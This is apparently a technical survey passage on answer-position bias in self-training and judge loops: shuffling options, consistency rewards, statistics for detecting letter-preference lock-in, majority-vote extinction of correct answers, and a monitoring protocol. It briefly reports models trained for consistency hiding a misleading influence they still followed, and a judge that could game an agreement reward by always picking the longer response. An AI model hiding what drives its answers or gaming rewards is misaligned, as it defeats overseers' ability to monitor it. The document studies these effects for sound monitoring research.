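Exact balance matters in small sets because chance can make them lopsided. With 40 two-option examples, the share of A targets has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and more than a quarter of such sets will be split 60:40 or worse. A developer can avoid this by shuffling a list of 20 As and 20 Bs and assigning the letters to the examples. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is only 0.5 points, so shuffling each example's options independently is enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) applies the same principle to a judge that picks a score from a list, using orders in which every score appears exactly twice in each position.

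Explanations need repair after the shuffle, since "option B is wrong because it ignores friction" may now refer to a different option. A program can replace the letter with the option's text. Phrases such as "the last two answers" are harder to find, and an option that reads "both A and C" also has to change. Dropping an example is safer than training on an explanation that supports one option and a target that names another.

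### What shuffling achieved in training

In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) compared finetuning with and without shuffled answer options, using the same training examples. They finetuned Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores each option directly. A larger language model had written and labelled the 2,818 examples. Before finetuning, Laya changed its answer to 25.8% of 951 test questions when the options were reordered. This fell to 11.4% after finetuning without shuffling and 7.2% after finetuning with it. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 86.6% and 86.3% respectively.

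Correct answers were spread evenly across the positions in both conditions, so the 4.2-point difference is the benefit that shuffling adds to balanced positions. Most of the improvement came from finetuning itself.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compared new answer orders with repeated ones. They trained a model based on Qwen3-1.7B on about 891,000 examples, again with correct answers spread evenly across positions. They measured the order loss, which is a model's average accuracy over several orders minus the share of questions it got right in all of them. The table gives averages over seven test sets.

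| Training | Average accuracy | Order loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Two passes, new order each time | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Four passes, new order each time | 67.7% | 9.5 |
| Four passes, same order each time | 67.1% | 14.2 |

Four passes with new answer orders reduced the loss by less than a point compared with a single pass. Accuracy on unfamiliar test sets also fell from 59.5% to 57.1%, probably because the model overfitted to repeated data. But a self-training loop often returns to the same questions, so it is more relevant to compare the two four-pass rows. Repeating one order raised the loss to 14.2 points, while new orders kept it at 9.5.

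The remaining loss also shows that training on balanced targets doesn't make a model ignore order. Liu and colleagues tried dividing out the model's overall preference for each position, but this didn't help, and they concluded that most of the sensitivity to order varied from question to question. Shuffling can even out the letter counts, one factor in the letter spread described earlier, and still leave many answers that change when the options are reordered.

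Neither experiment was a self-training loop, and both used models that score options instead of writing a letter. The arithmetic above shows how reshuffling changes one round of data. No published study appears to isolate the effect of randomising answer position over many rounds of self-training, so how much it slows a preference for one letter is unknown.

### How many orders to use

Shuffling the answers once before the model selects one, and again independently before training, keeps the model's preference for particular answer letters out of the training targets. This requires no extra model runs. Repeating the selection with the answers in other orders helps identify arbitrary choices.

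| Orders in which the model chooses | Answers needed, four options | Answers needed, ten options | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1 | Arbitrary choices of text |
| An order and its reverse | 2 | 2 | Part of a preference for one letter |
| All rotations | 4 | 10 | Effects of which options are neighbours |
| All permutations | 24 | 3,628,800 | None from order |

With two options, the middle two schemes and the full set of permutations all use the same pair of orders. With four, using an order and its reverse cancels only some position preferences. If a preference adds 3 points to the option at A, 2 at B, 1 at C and none at D, every text gains 3 points in total across the two orders, so the preference cancels. If it adds 3 points at A and nothing elsewhere, the two texts at the ends gain 3 points each and the two in the middle gain none.

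Rotating the options puts each one in position A once, but most keep the same neighbours. This may explain why random orders worked better when Liu and colleagues averaged a model's probabilities over several option orders on ten-option questions. Ten rotations left an order loss of 8.7 points, while eight random orders left 7.8 and took less compute. Ok and colleagues point out that the flip rate over rotations is only a lower bound on the rate over all possible orders.

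*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) added one reversed order to the four rotations to break up neighbouring options. In its training runs, five orders worked better than four. Using all 24 raised the accuracy of majority answers on a small version of MMLU from 75% to 77%, but took nearly five times as much compute.

Their set of five orders is not balanced, because the option that starts last comes first in two of them. A model that always answers A would choose that option twice and each of the others once, so that option would win a majority vote. Zheng and colleagues had reference answers to correct this, but a majority-vote loop would reward whichever option happened to start last. Adding the reverse of every rotation, for eight orders in all, would restore the balance.

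In *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026), a model chose D on 22 of 50 questions. A majority vote over the answer texts it chose under the original option order, its reverse and one rotation changed four answers and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. The vote still gave D on 20 questions. Only four answers were now wrong, so D was correct on at least 16 of those 20. Much of the apparent preference for D therefore arose because D was often the correct answer.

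Another approach is to hide the order of the options from the selecting model. Liu and colleagues did this with tree attention, which lets the model read each option with the question but not with the other options. The order loss was zero, average accuracy matched the ordinary model's, and each question needed only one pass. Like the small network from which Ding removed the shared direction, this design makes the habit impossible. It suits a separate judge or selector better than a model that has to write an answer letter.

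### Judges and preference data

A DPO pair has no option letters, so only the order in which the judge sees the responses matters. If the judge always sees the newer model's response first, a preference for the first position becomes a preference for the newer model's responses. Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped, as in the earlier example, removes the pairs decided by position but requires judging every pair twice.

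Several projects have trained the judge itself to give the same verdict in both orders. *J4R* (2025) notes that adding both orders as separate examples doubles the training set, and instead groups the two orders within one update. Zheng and colleagues also group them, and their method compares each sample's reward with the group average. If a judge always answers A and each order has its own group, all the samples in a group earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the habit stays. If both orders share a group, the correct As get a positive advantage and the wrong As a negative one. The effects on the judge's preference for the letter A roughly cancel, and the remaining signal trains it to tell the responses apart.

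Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same verdict in both orders on 25.2% of MT-Bench pairs before ordinary reinforcement learning and on 80.6% after it. The share reached 88.0% when Zheng and colleagues added the shared average and a reward for consistency.

The trained judge still had a position bias on harder pairs. On JudgeBench, 79.0% of its verdicts stayed the same when only the labels changed, compared with 45.5% when only the order changed. During training, a response's label and position had always changed together.

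In a loop without an answer key, it matters whether a consistency reward depends on correctness or only on agreement between the two orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, gave the reward only when the judge chose the better response in both orders. They knew which response was better because they had deliberately made the other one poor. The share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though this reflects the whole training method and not the consistency reward alone. Zheng and colleagues reward agreement separately from correctness. In a loop with no labels, only the agreement reward would remain, and a judge could earn all of it by always choosing the longer response.

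### Habits that have no order to shuffle

Randomising answer position doesn't remove cues in the text itself, such as length, tone and favourite phrases. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) demonstrates this with legal multiple-choice questions that models answered after seeing only the options. Averaging over four placements of the right option changed the scores by at most 0.022, because the models were recognising something in the wording of the options.

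Such cues can also harm training that uses correct labels. Guo and colleagues trained models on two-option questions and varied only the wrong option. Llama's accuracy on ten-option questions was 49.4% when the wrong option was the one the model was least likely to pick, compared with 52.4% when it was chosen at random. Qwen2's accuracy was 39.9% and 46.7%, respectively. An obviously wrong option lets a model find the right answer by elimination whatever order the options appear in, so the remedy is to write more plausible wrong options.

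### Consistent answers tend to be easy ones

Consistency filtering changes which questions the model trains on. Khan and L divided their test questions into thirds by Laya's confidence before finetuning. Laya's answers flipped on 54% of the least confident third, 16% of the middle third and 8% of the most confident third. If a filter kept only stable answers, the least confident third would make up only about a fifth of the questions kept.

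Filtering out inconsistent questions may make the loop more stable, since in Ding's theory a shared habit grows on undecided questions. It also leaves less to learn, as Shafayat and colleagues found when they trained only on problems with high agreement. Sending the inconsistent questions to an outside check would keep them in the training set. The filter can't detect consistent mistakes, so the questions that pass also need some checking.

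### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Since shuffling can't control length, a developer might add a penalty for long answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model. With the strongest penalty, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on open questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

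Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Unwanted features of a text are often correlated, so a penalty on one can move the training pressure to another. For example, a penalty on length also discourages hedging, because hedging takes extra words. Accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions did not change, so a developer who tested only with those would have missed the damage.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. The side effects appear in what the model writes after training, so a developer has to compare models trained with and without the correction, measuring both quality and the other unwanted features. The correction worked if quality rises and the other features do not change, but it has replaced one bias with another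 if quality does not improve and another feature shifts. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to show which had happened. In a self-training loop, the next round starts from whatever bias the correction has strengthened.

The result applies less directly to shuffling than to penalties. Long answers often contain useful material, so a length penalty also discourages that material, whereas after an independent shuffle an option's letter is unrelated to its content. With shuffling, a model could still rely on another shortcut, such as choosing the longest option, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test this.

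Training a model for consistency can make any remaining influence on its answers harder to spot. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two models to give the same full response to a question with and without a misleading argument for a wrong option. The models followed such arguments less often, but when they still followed one, they were less likely to mention it. An alternative that based the reward only on how often the model chose the suggested option mostly avoided this side effect. For a loop that asks each question with its options in several orders, it is safer to compare the text of the chosen options and let the explanations differ.

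## Detecting lock-in across rounds

A model's share of A answers can rise from 52% to 55% between two rounds for three reasons. The test result may have varied while the model's preference stayed the same. Training may have shifted the preference by chance, because each round samples a limited number of answers and trains on them in a random order. Or the loop may push the preference in the same direction every round. A developer can't distinguish these causes from one pair of results, and relying on that pair could lead them to stop a healthy loop or let a preference lock in.

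### Measurement noise, training noise and a systematic push

Developers can track a habit with a probe set, a fixed set of questions that they never train on and put to the model after every round. Let h_t be the share of A answers the model would give after round t on an unlimited supply of such questions, and y_t the share it gives on the actual set. Then

- y_t = h_t + e_t
- h_{t+1} = h_t + b(h_t) + u_t

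The measurement noise e_t affects a single reading but doesn't change the model. The training noise u_t does change the model, and the next round starts from that changed model. If each round instead restarts from the original model, this noise reaches the next round only through the training data. The systematic push b(h_t) is the average change the loop would produce over many repeats from the same state, and it can depend on the habit's current strength.

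Adding probe questions reduces only e_t. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this term into prediction noise, which arises when a model samples different answers to the same question, and data noise, which arises because a different set of questions would have given a different score. A model that answers deterministically gets the same score each time it repeats a fixed test, but that score can still differ from h_t, and its repeatability doesn't show how much the next training run will vary.

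Training noise can be the larger problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos finetuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). They ran the same training three times and changed only the random seed, which set the adapter's starting values and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. The usual error margin for a test of that size is 3.4 points either way, but the runs differed by up to 7.7 points. The models answered deterministically, so none of that difference came from sampling their answers.

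Changing the seed can also shift which answer a model prefers. On logic questions with the answers True, False and Unknown, one of the study's models recognised 84.7% of the true statements, while another with a different seed recognised 17.3% because it answered Unknown more often. Other habits barely changed between seeds. All three runs reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. A developer therefore has to measure training noise separately for each habit. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this noise, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the scores ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

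### Why consecutive rounds are not independent samples

Each round of a loop starts from the previous round's result, so ten rounds of one loop don't give ten independent measurements. Suppose the loop has no systematic push and each round changes the share of A by an independent random amount, as likely up as down, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. These changes add up, so the standard deviation of the total change is 3.2 points after 10 rounds and 10 points after 100.

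A loop that is only wandering can easily look as if it has a trend. The chance that all ten later models lie on the same side of the starting model is about 35%, compared with 0.2% if the ten positions were independent and equally likely to fall on either side. For the same reason, fitting a regression line through the rounds with errors treated as independent will often give a significant slope.

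Measurement noise misleads in the opposite way. If the round 3 reading is too high by chance, the measured change from round 2 to round 3 will be too high, and the change from round 3 to round 4 will be too low. A rise followed by a fall is therefore weak evidence that the loop has corrected itself.

### What parallel runs add

To judge training noise, a developer has to start several runs from the same model with different seeds. The average of the runs and the spread between them help to separate three kinds of change:

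| What is happening | Average over the runs | Spread between the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | Stays near the start | Grows with the square root of the number of rounds |
| The loop amplifies whichever letter gets ahead by chance | Stays near the start | Grows faster and faster, and the runs lock into different letters |
| The loop pushes towards one letter | Moves towards that letter | Can stay small |

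The middle case is easy to miss because every run has locked in but the average over runs hasn't changed. In Hwang and colleagues' simulated races, runs from the same starting point also ended with different winners. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes similar sensitivity outside a self-training loop. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, changing only the seed could determine whether Llama-2 learned the task or collapsed.

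The number of runs depends on the noise. To detect a difference Δ between two training methods with 90% power at the 5% level, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation s, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × s / Δ]² runs per method.

With s = 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40. They could not do that many runs in either case. A developer who compares several runs with their shared starting model needs about half as many, because the starting model adds no training noise. As a simple check, if six runs are each equally likely to move either way, the chance that all six move the same way is 3%.

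### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses A on 52% of two-option questions, an excess of 2 points, and the loop makes the excess grow by 30% a round.

| Round | Expected excess | Change since round 0 | Change since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
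| 8 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 27.6 | 25.6 | 6.4 |

If the developer asks 400 questions, each in one random order, the standard error of the share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. A model with no preference then scores within 4.9 points of 50% in 95% of tests, and the expected excess does not exceed 4.9 points until round 4. With 1,600 questions, the standard error halves to 1.25 points and the margin to 2.45 points, which the expected excess exceeds at round 1.

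Even then, detection is far from certain, because the actual reading falls below the expected one about half the time. With 400 questions, the chance of a reading above the band is about 63% at round 4 and does not reach 80% until round 5. With 1,600 questions, it is about 55% at round 1 and does not reach 80% until round 3.

A reading outside the band shows that the model prefers A, but the model may have had that preference from the start. Showing that the preference has grown requires comparing readings from different rounds.

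### Comparing with round 0

Comparing each round with round 0 detects drift earlier than comparing it with the previous round, because it measures the accumulated change with about the same noise. If each round uses 400 fresh questions, the 95% band for a difference between two readings is about ±6.9 points, and it narrows slightly as the share of A choices moves away from 50%. The change since round 0 exceeds the band at round 6, but the change since the previous round doesn't exceed it until round 10, when the model already chooses A 78% of the time.

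Comparing consecutive rounds is even less useful once a habit has locked in. A model that answers A every time doesn't change from one round to the next, so the comparison gives the same result as for a healthy model that has stopped changing.

Asking every model the same questions reduces the noise further. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* estimates that this can detect differences several times smaller. If 10% of the 400 questions get a different letter than at round 0, the standard error of the change is about √(0.10 / 400), or 1.6 points, compared with 3.5 when each round uses new questions. The expected change since round 0 then leaves the band at round 4. If consecutive models also differ on 10% of the questions, the expected change since the previous round leaves the band at round 8.

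However, a chance error in the round 0 score affects every later comparison. If that score was 2 points too low, every later model will seem to have gained 2 points more than it did. Extra questions are therefore most useful at round 0, before the loop begins.

### Asking in both orders

The probe can also ask each question in both orders. As in the earlier calculation of letter spread, only questions on which the chosen text changes can then make the letter shares uneven, so the rest add no noise. If F is the order flip rate and n the number of questions, the standard error is about

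½ × √(F / n).

With 400 questions and an order flip rate of 20%, the standard error is 1.1 points. Asking each question in both orders takes 800 answers and is more precise than asking 1,600 questions once each. The expected excess in the example is already outside the 95% band at round 1. The second order helps less as the flip rate rises, and it doesn't reduce the standard error at all if every answer depends on the order.

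The formula counts questions rather than answers, because two answers to the same question are not independent evidence. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, standard errors that allow for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually report. Asking 100 questions 16 times each is therefore no substitute for asking 1,600 different questions. If the answer is a single letter, the developer can also read the model's probability for each option, which removes the noise from sampling answers and can show a shift before any answer changes.

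### False alarms and missed changes

A developer who tests ten rounds at the 95% level has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Comparing every pair of models raises that chance, because K models give K(K − 1)/2 pairs (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026). Round 0 and ten later models make 55 pairs, but only ten include round 0. Using a 99.5% band for each of those ten keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below about 5%. In the two-order example, this widens the band from 2.2 to 3.1 points and delays expected detection by one round.

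A result inside the band doesn't prove that nothing has changed, because the test may be too small to detect a change. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) dealt with this by setting a margin of 2 percentage points in advance and planning to test whether the difference made by shuffling answer options or using different prompts lay inside it. The set of 1,037 LSAT questions was large enough for that margin, but a newer set of 77 was not. If 5% of the answers change with no net effect, the 90% interval for the difference is 1.1 points either way with 1,037 questions and 4.2 with 77.

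On the larger set, none of the eight models differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also met the 2-point margin in all nine of their comparisons. The two small models met it in none because their answers varied too much, so they may still have differed between prompts.

### The correct-answer extinction window

Average accuracy can also hide changes that go in opposite directions, so Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B by majority vote on up to four sets of maths problems. Each vote used 64 answers, and the update used 32 of them. Each problem appeared 30 or 60 times in training.

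For every problem, they compared the share of correct answers at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five, and sorted the problems into six groups:

| Group | Correct at the start | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stably right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Marginally degraded | 15–70% | More than 15 points lower |
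| Marginally stable | 15–70% | Any other result |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

In Lin and colleagues' main count, 44.5% of problems were stably right, 21.6% were degraded and only 0.7% were learned. They conclude that majority-vote training mostly strengthens answers the model could already produce, while the model loses about 31 right answers for each new one it learns.

The ratio depends heavily on the definitions and the choice of models. A problem that rises from 20% to 90% correct counts as marginally stable, because only problems that start below 15% can count as learned, but one that falls from 75% to 50% counts as degraded. Most of the degradation came from the weakest model. On the MATH-500 problem set, the share of problems that degraded was 53.8% for Llama, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

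Some of the Llama results are hard to reconcile. On MATH-500, only 2.8% of problems ended stably right, and the degraded ones lost 63 points of accuracy on average. Given the limits of each group, final accuracy could be at most about 45%, but Lin and colleagues report 52.1%, up from 43.9% before training. The reported accuracy may come from another checkpoint or sampling method, but the two sets of figures can't describe the same answers. The evidence that some right answers disappear is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many do.

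The timing of the loss is the more useful finding. On the Llama problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period the correct-answer extinction window, because the right answer can still win then but rarely comes back later. This fits the short early race in the single-question theory.

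They track the window with the agreement rate described earlier and the round-to-round flip rate, which is the share of problems whose majority answer changes between consecutive steps. Neither measure needs reference answers. In many runs, the flip rate rose early, while answers were competing for the majority, and then fell as the votes settled. For Llama on MATH-500, correct answers made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it fell.

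Lin and colleagues call the agreement rate the "match rate", but in their introduction they use the term for the share of problems on which the majority answer is correct. A high match rate in that sense is desirable, whereas a high agreement rate, which is what the term means elsewhere in the paper, can equally mean that the model has become unanimous about wrong answers.

### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues then built TTRL-Guard (TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning), which uses these measures to adjust training on individual problems. For each problem, it records how often the majority answer changed over the last five steps. It uses three interventions.

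**Smaller rewards for unstable votes.** The reward shrinks by a fraction equal to half the flip rate, and by a further 30% if the flip rate is above 0.3 and the agreement rate is above 0.6. For example, if the majority answer changed in two of the last five steps and 70% of the current samples agree, the reward's weight is (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) × 0.7 = 0.56. A problem whose answer has never had much competition gets a 15% reduction. According to the abstract, this part reduces updates when the flip rate declines, but the formula increases the weight instead.

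**Rewards for minority answers.** While a problem's flip rate is above 0.3, any answer that gets at least a quarter of the samples earns a small reward even if it loses the vote. This gives a correct minority answer more time. It also rewards popular wrong answers, and results got worse when the minority reward had too much weight.

**Skipped updates.** If a problem's votes were once unstable but average agreement has since risen above 50%, training skips the problem 70% of the time. The rule can't distinguish correct majorities from wrong ones, so it slows learning on some problems where the vote settled on the right answer.

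The table gives average accuracy over the four problem sets, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary majority vote | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

For Llama on MATH-500, the share of problems that degraded, including marginal cases, fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, and the share that stayed right rose from 2.8% to 32.0%. Learned problems rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the benefit came almost entirely from keeping right answers. A rival method that weights votes by confidence averaged slightly higher accuracy with Llama, at 29.6%.

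Lin and colleagues emphasise a relative gain of 54% for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, from 15.6% to 24.1%. That set has 30 problems, so the gain is between two and three problems. The method worked best where the model began with 30–70% accuracy, and they warn that its thresholds may need tuning for each set of problems. They checked the thresholds on Qwen2.5-7B and MATH-500, which also appear in the main comparison.

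They also describe the lower peak in the flip rate under TTRL-Guard as causal evidence that controlling flips protects accuracy. But smaller and fewer updates would make votes change less often anyway. To test the causal claim, they would need to compare TTRL-Guard with a method that reduces updates by the same amount on randomly chosen problems.

### Why a falling flip rate is ambiguous

A majority vote can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer or because a small sample happens to favour one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the chance that a vote of m samples picks the less probable answer. The chance U that the vote is wrong is then

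U = B + (1 − 2B) × V.

If the model favours the right answer, U equals V. If it favours the wrong one, U equals 1 − V, and the vote is right only when sampling error happens to rescue it. Wang and colleagues also prove that

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

where ρ is the probability that one sample is correct. Taking more samples therefore makes V shrink quickly, but it can't change B. It makes a good majority more reliable and a bad one more reliably wrong.

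The flip rate depends on V alone. Two votes by the same model disagree with probability 2V(1 − V), whichever answer is correct. With 32 samples and half of the ties counted each way, this gives:

| Probability of the right answer | Chance that the vote is wrong | Chance that two votes differ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 13% | 22% |
| 40% | 87% | 22% |
| 20% | 99.99% | 0.02% |

When training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the flip rate falls from 22% to almost zero. It falls by the same amount when training lowers accuracy from 40% to 20%, and the agreement rate rises equally in both cases. A falling flip rate therefore shows that the votes are settling on answers, but only an outside check can show whether those answers are right.

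Changing the test can also lower the flip rate, even if the model stays the same. If a model picks one of two options 60% of the time, two majority votes differ about 41% of the time with 8 samples each and 22% with 32. Developers therefore have to keep the number of samples, temperature and option order fixed to compare flip rates over time.

Wang and colleagues observed the harmful case with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. Almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the agreement rate rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Without reference answers, the rising agreement would have looked like successful learning.

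Their training method gives smaller updates to questions with weak majorities. It matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and problem set. But it addresses only sampling error, so a strong wrong majority still gets a large update. Their results also suggest the damage from such loops varies a lot. Their method retained correct answers to about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that the initial vote had solved, using the same Llama model as Lin and colleagues.

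Another of their results shows why accuracy should be reported alongside how often the model chose each letter. Ordinary majority voting lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the maths part of MMLU-Pro from 39.5% to 10.9%. With ten options, a model that always chose the same letter would score about 10%. The drop could therefore reflect a preference for one letter, but it could also reflect random choices or answers in an unreadable format. Measuring the share of answers that went to each letter would help distinguish these explanations.

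### A monitoring protocol

No published study has tested a complete monitoring system for self-training loops. The following protocol combines the methods above with the earlier findings on letter, position and content habits.

1. **Fix a probe set before round 1.** It should include questions on which the model is undecided, since a shared habit can grow there first, and questions with more and fewer options than the training data. For training questions with a short list of answers, the lock-in law can also identify close contests in advance.
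2. **Ask in balanced orders after every round.** With two options, use both orders. With more, use all rotations and their reverses. On part of the set, move the labels separately from the texts to distinguish letter habits from position habits.
3. **Record letter shares and the order flip rate.** Even letter shares alone don't rule out a habit.
4. **Measure content directly.** Record answer length, repeated phrases, tone and the most common final answer across unrelated questions.
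5. **Use a judge frozen at round 0.** Keep its parameters, its instructions and the order of the responses the same in every round.
6. **Check some answers from outside.** Use reference answers, programs or people on questions that the loop never trains on.
7. **Start several runs from the same model.** Add a control loop that selects its outputs at random, so that the effects of selection don't get mixed up with the effects of further training.
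8. **Write the stopping rules before training, and save every checkpoint.**

Before the first round, the developer can test the protocol itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and finetunes models on increasing shares of harmful advice to see how large a change must be for the test to detect it. For a habit of choosing a particular letter, a developer could finetune copies of the model on separate datasets in which 52%, 55% and 60% of the targets are A.

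Kaplan's results also show that a single score or setting can miss a change in behaviour. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour clearly shifted, but the overall score across all seven did not. When it reasoned before answering, a reasoning model trained on advice that was up to three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model showed more of the harmful behaviour the more harmful advice it had been trained on. If a loop's model can answer with or without reasoning, the probe should use both settings.

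Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, which is a reason to freeze the judge. A constant error, such as rating every answer two points too high, does cancel, but a preference for a feature that the loop is changing does not. If the judge scores long answers higher and the answers grow longer, the scores rise even though the judge hasn't changed. Measuring length separately reveals this.

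Stopping rules should combine several signals. For example, a developer could stop the loop if the average letter share across runs has moved at least 5 points from round 0 and the change lies outside the corrected band. A second rule could apply to the spread between runs, to catch runs that lock into different letters. A third could stop the loop if accuracy on the outside-checked questions falls while the agreement rate rises. The control loop helps the developer set the thresholds because it shows how large these changes become without a selection effect.

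A threshold that is too high misses slow growth, as the 15-point rule for seeded traits did. The model collapse step described earlier comes far too late to be a useful warning, because almost none of the rewards are correct by then.

The probe also has to run often enough to catch early warning signs. In the runs described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, an agent's behaviour changed about 15 steps before its reward collapsed, with the number of turns per task jumping to about 1.5 times the usual level. The guide calls that figure a rule of thumb, and a majority-vote loop may give more or less warning. A probe run every 50 steps would often miss a 15-step warning.

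When an alarm goes off, *What Broke & Why* recommends saving a checkpoint immediately and then reducing the learning rate or otherwise intervening, without waiting for the reward to fall. For a growing letter habit, it may be better to continue from an earlier checkpoint, because the habit was growing before the test could detect it and a loop resumed from the latest model would keep that growth.
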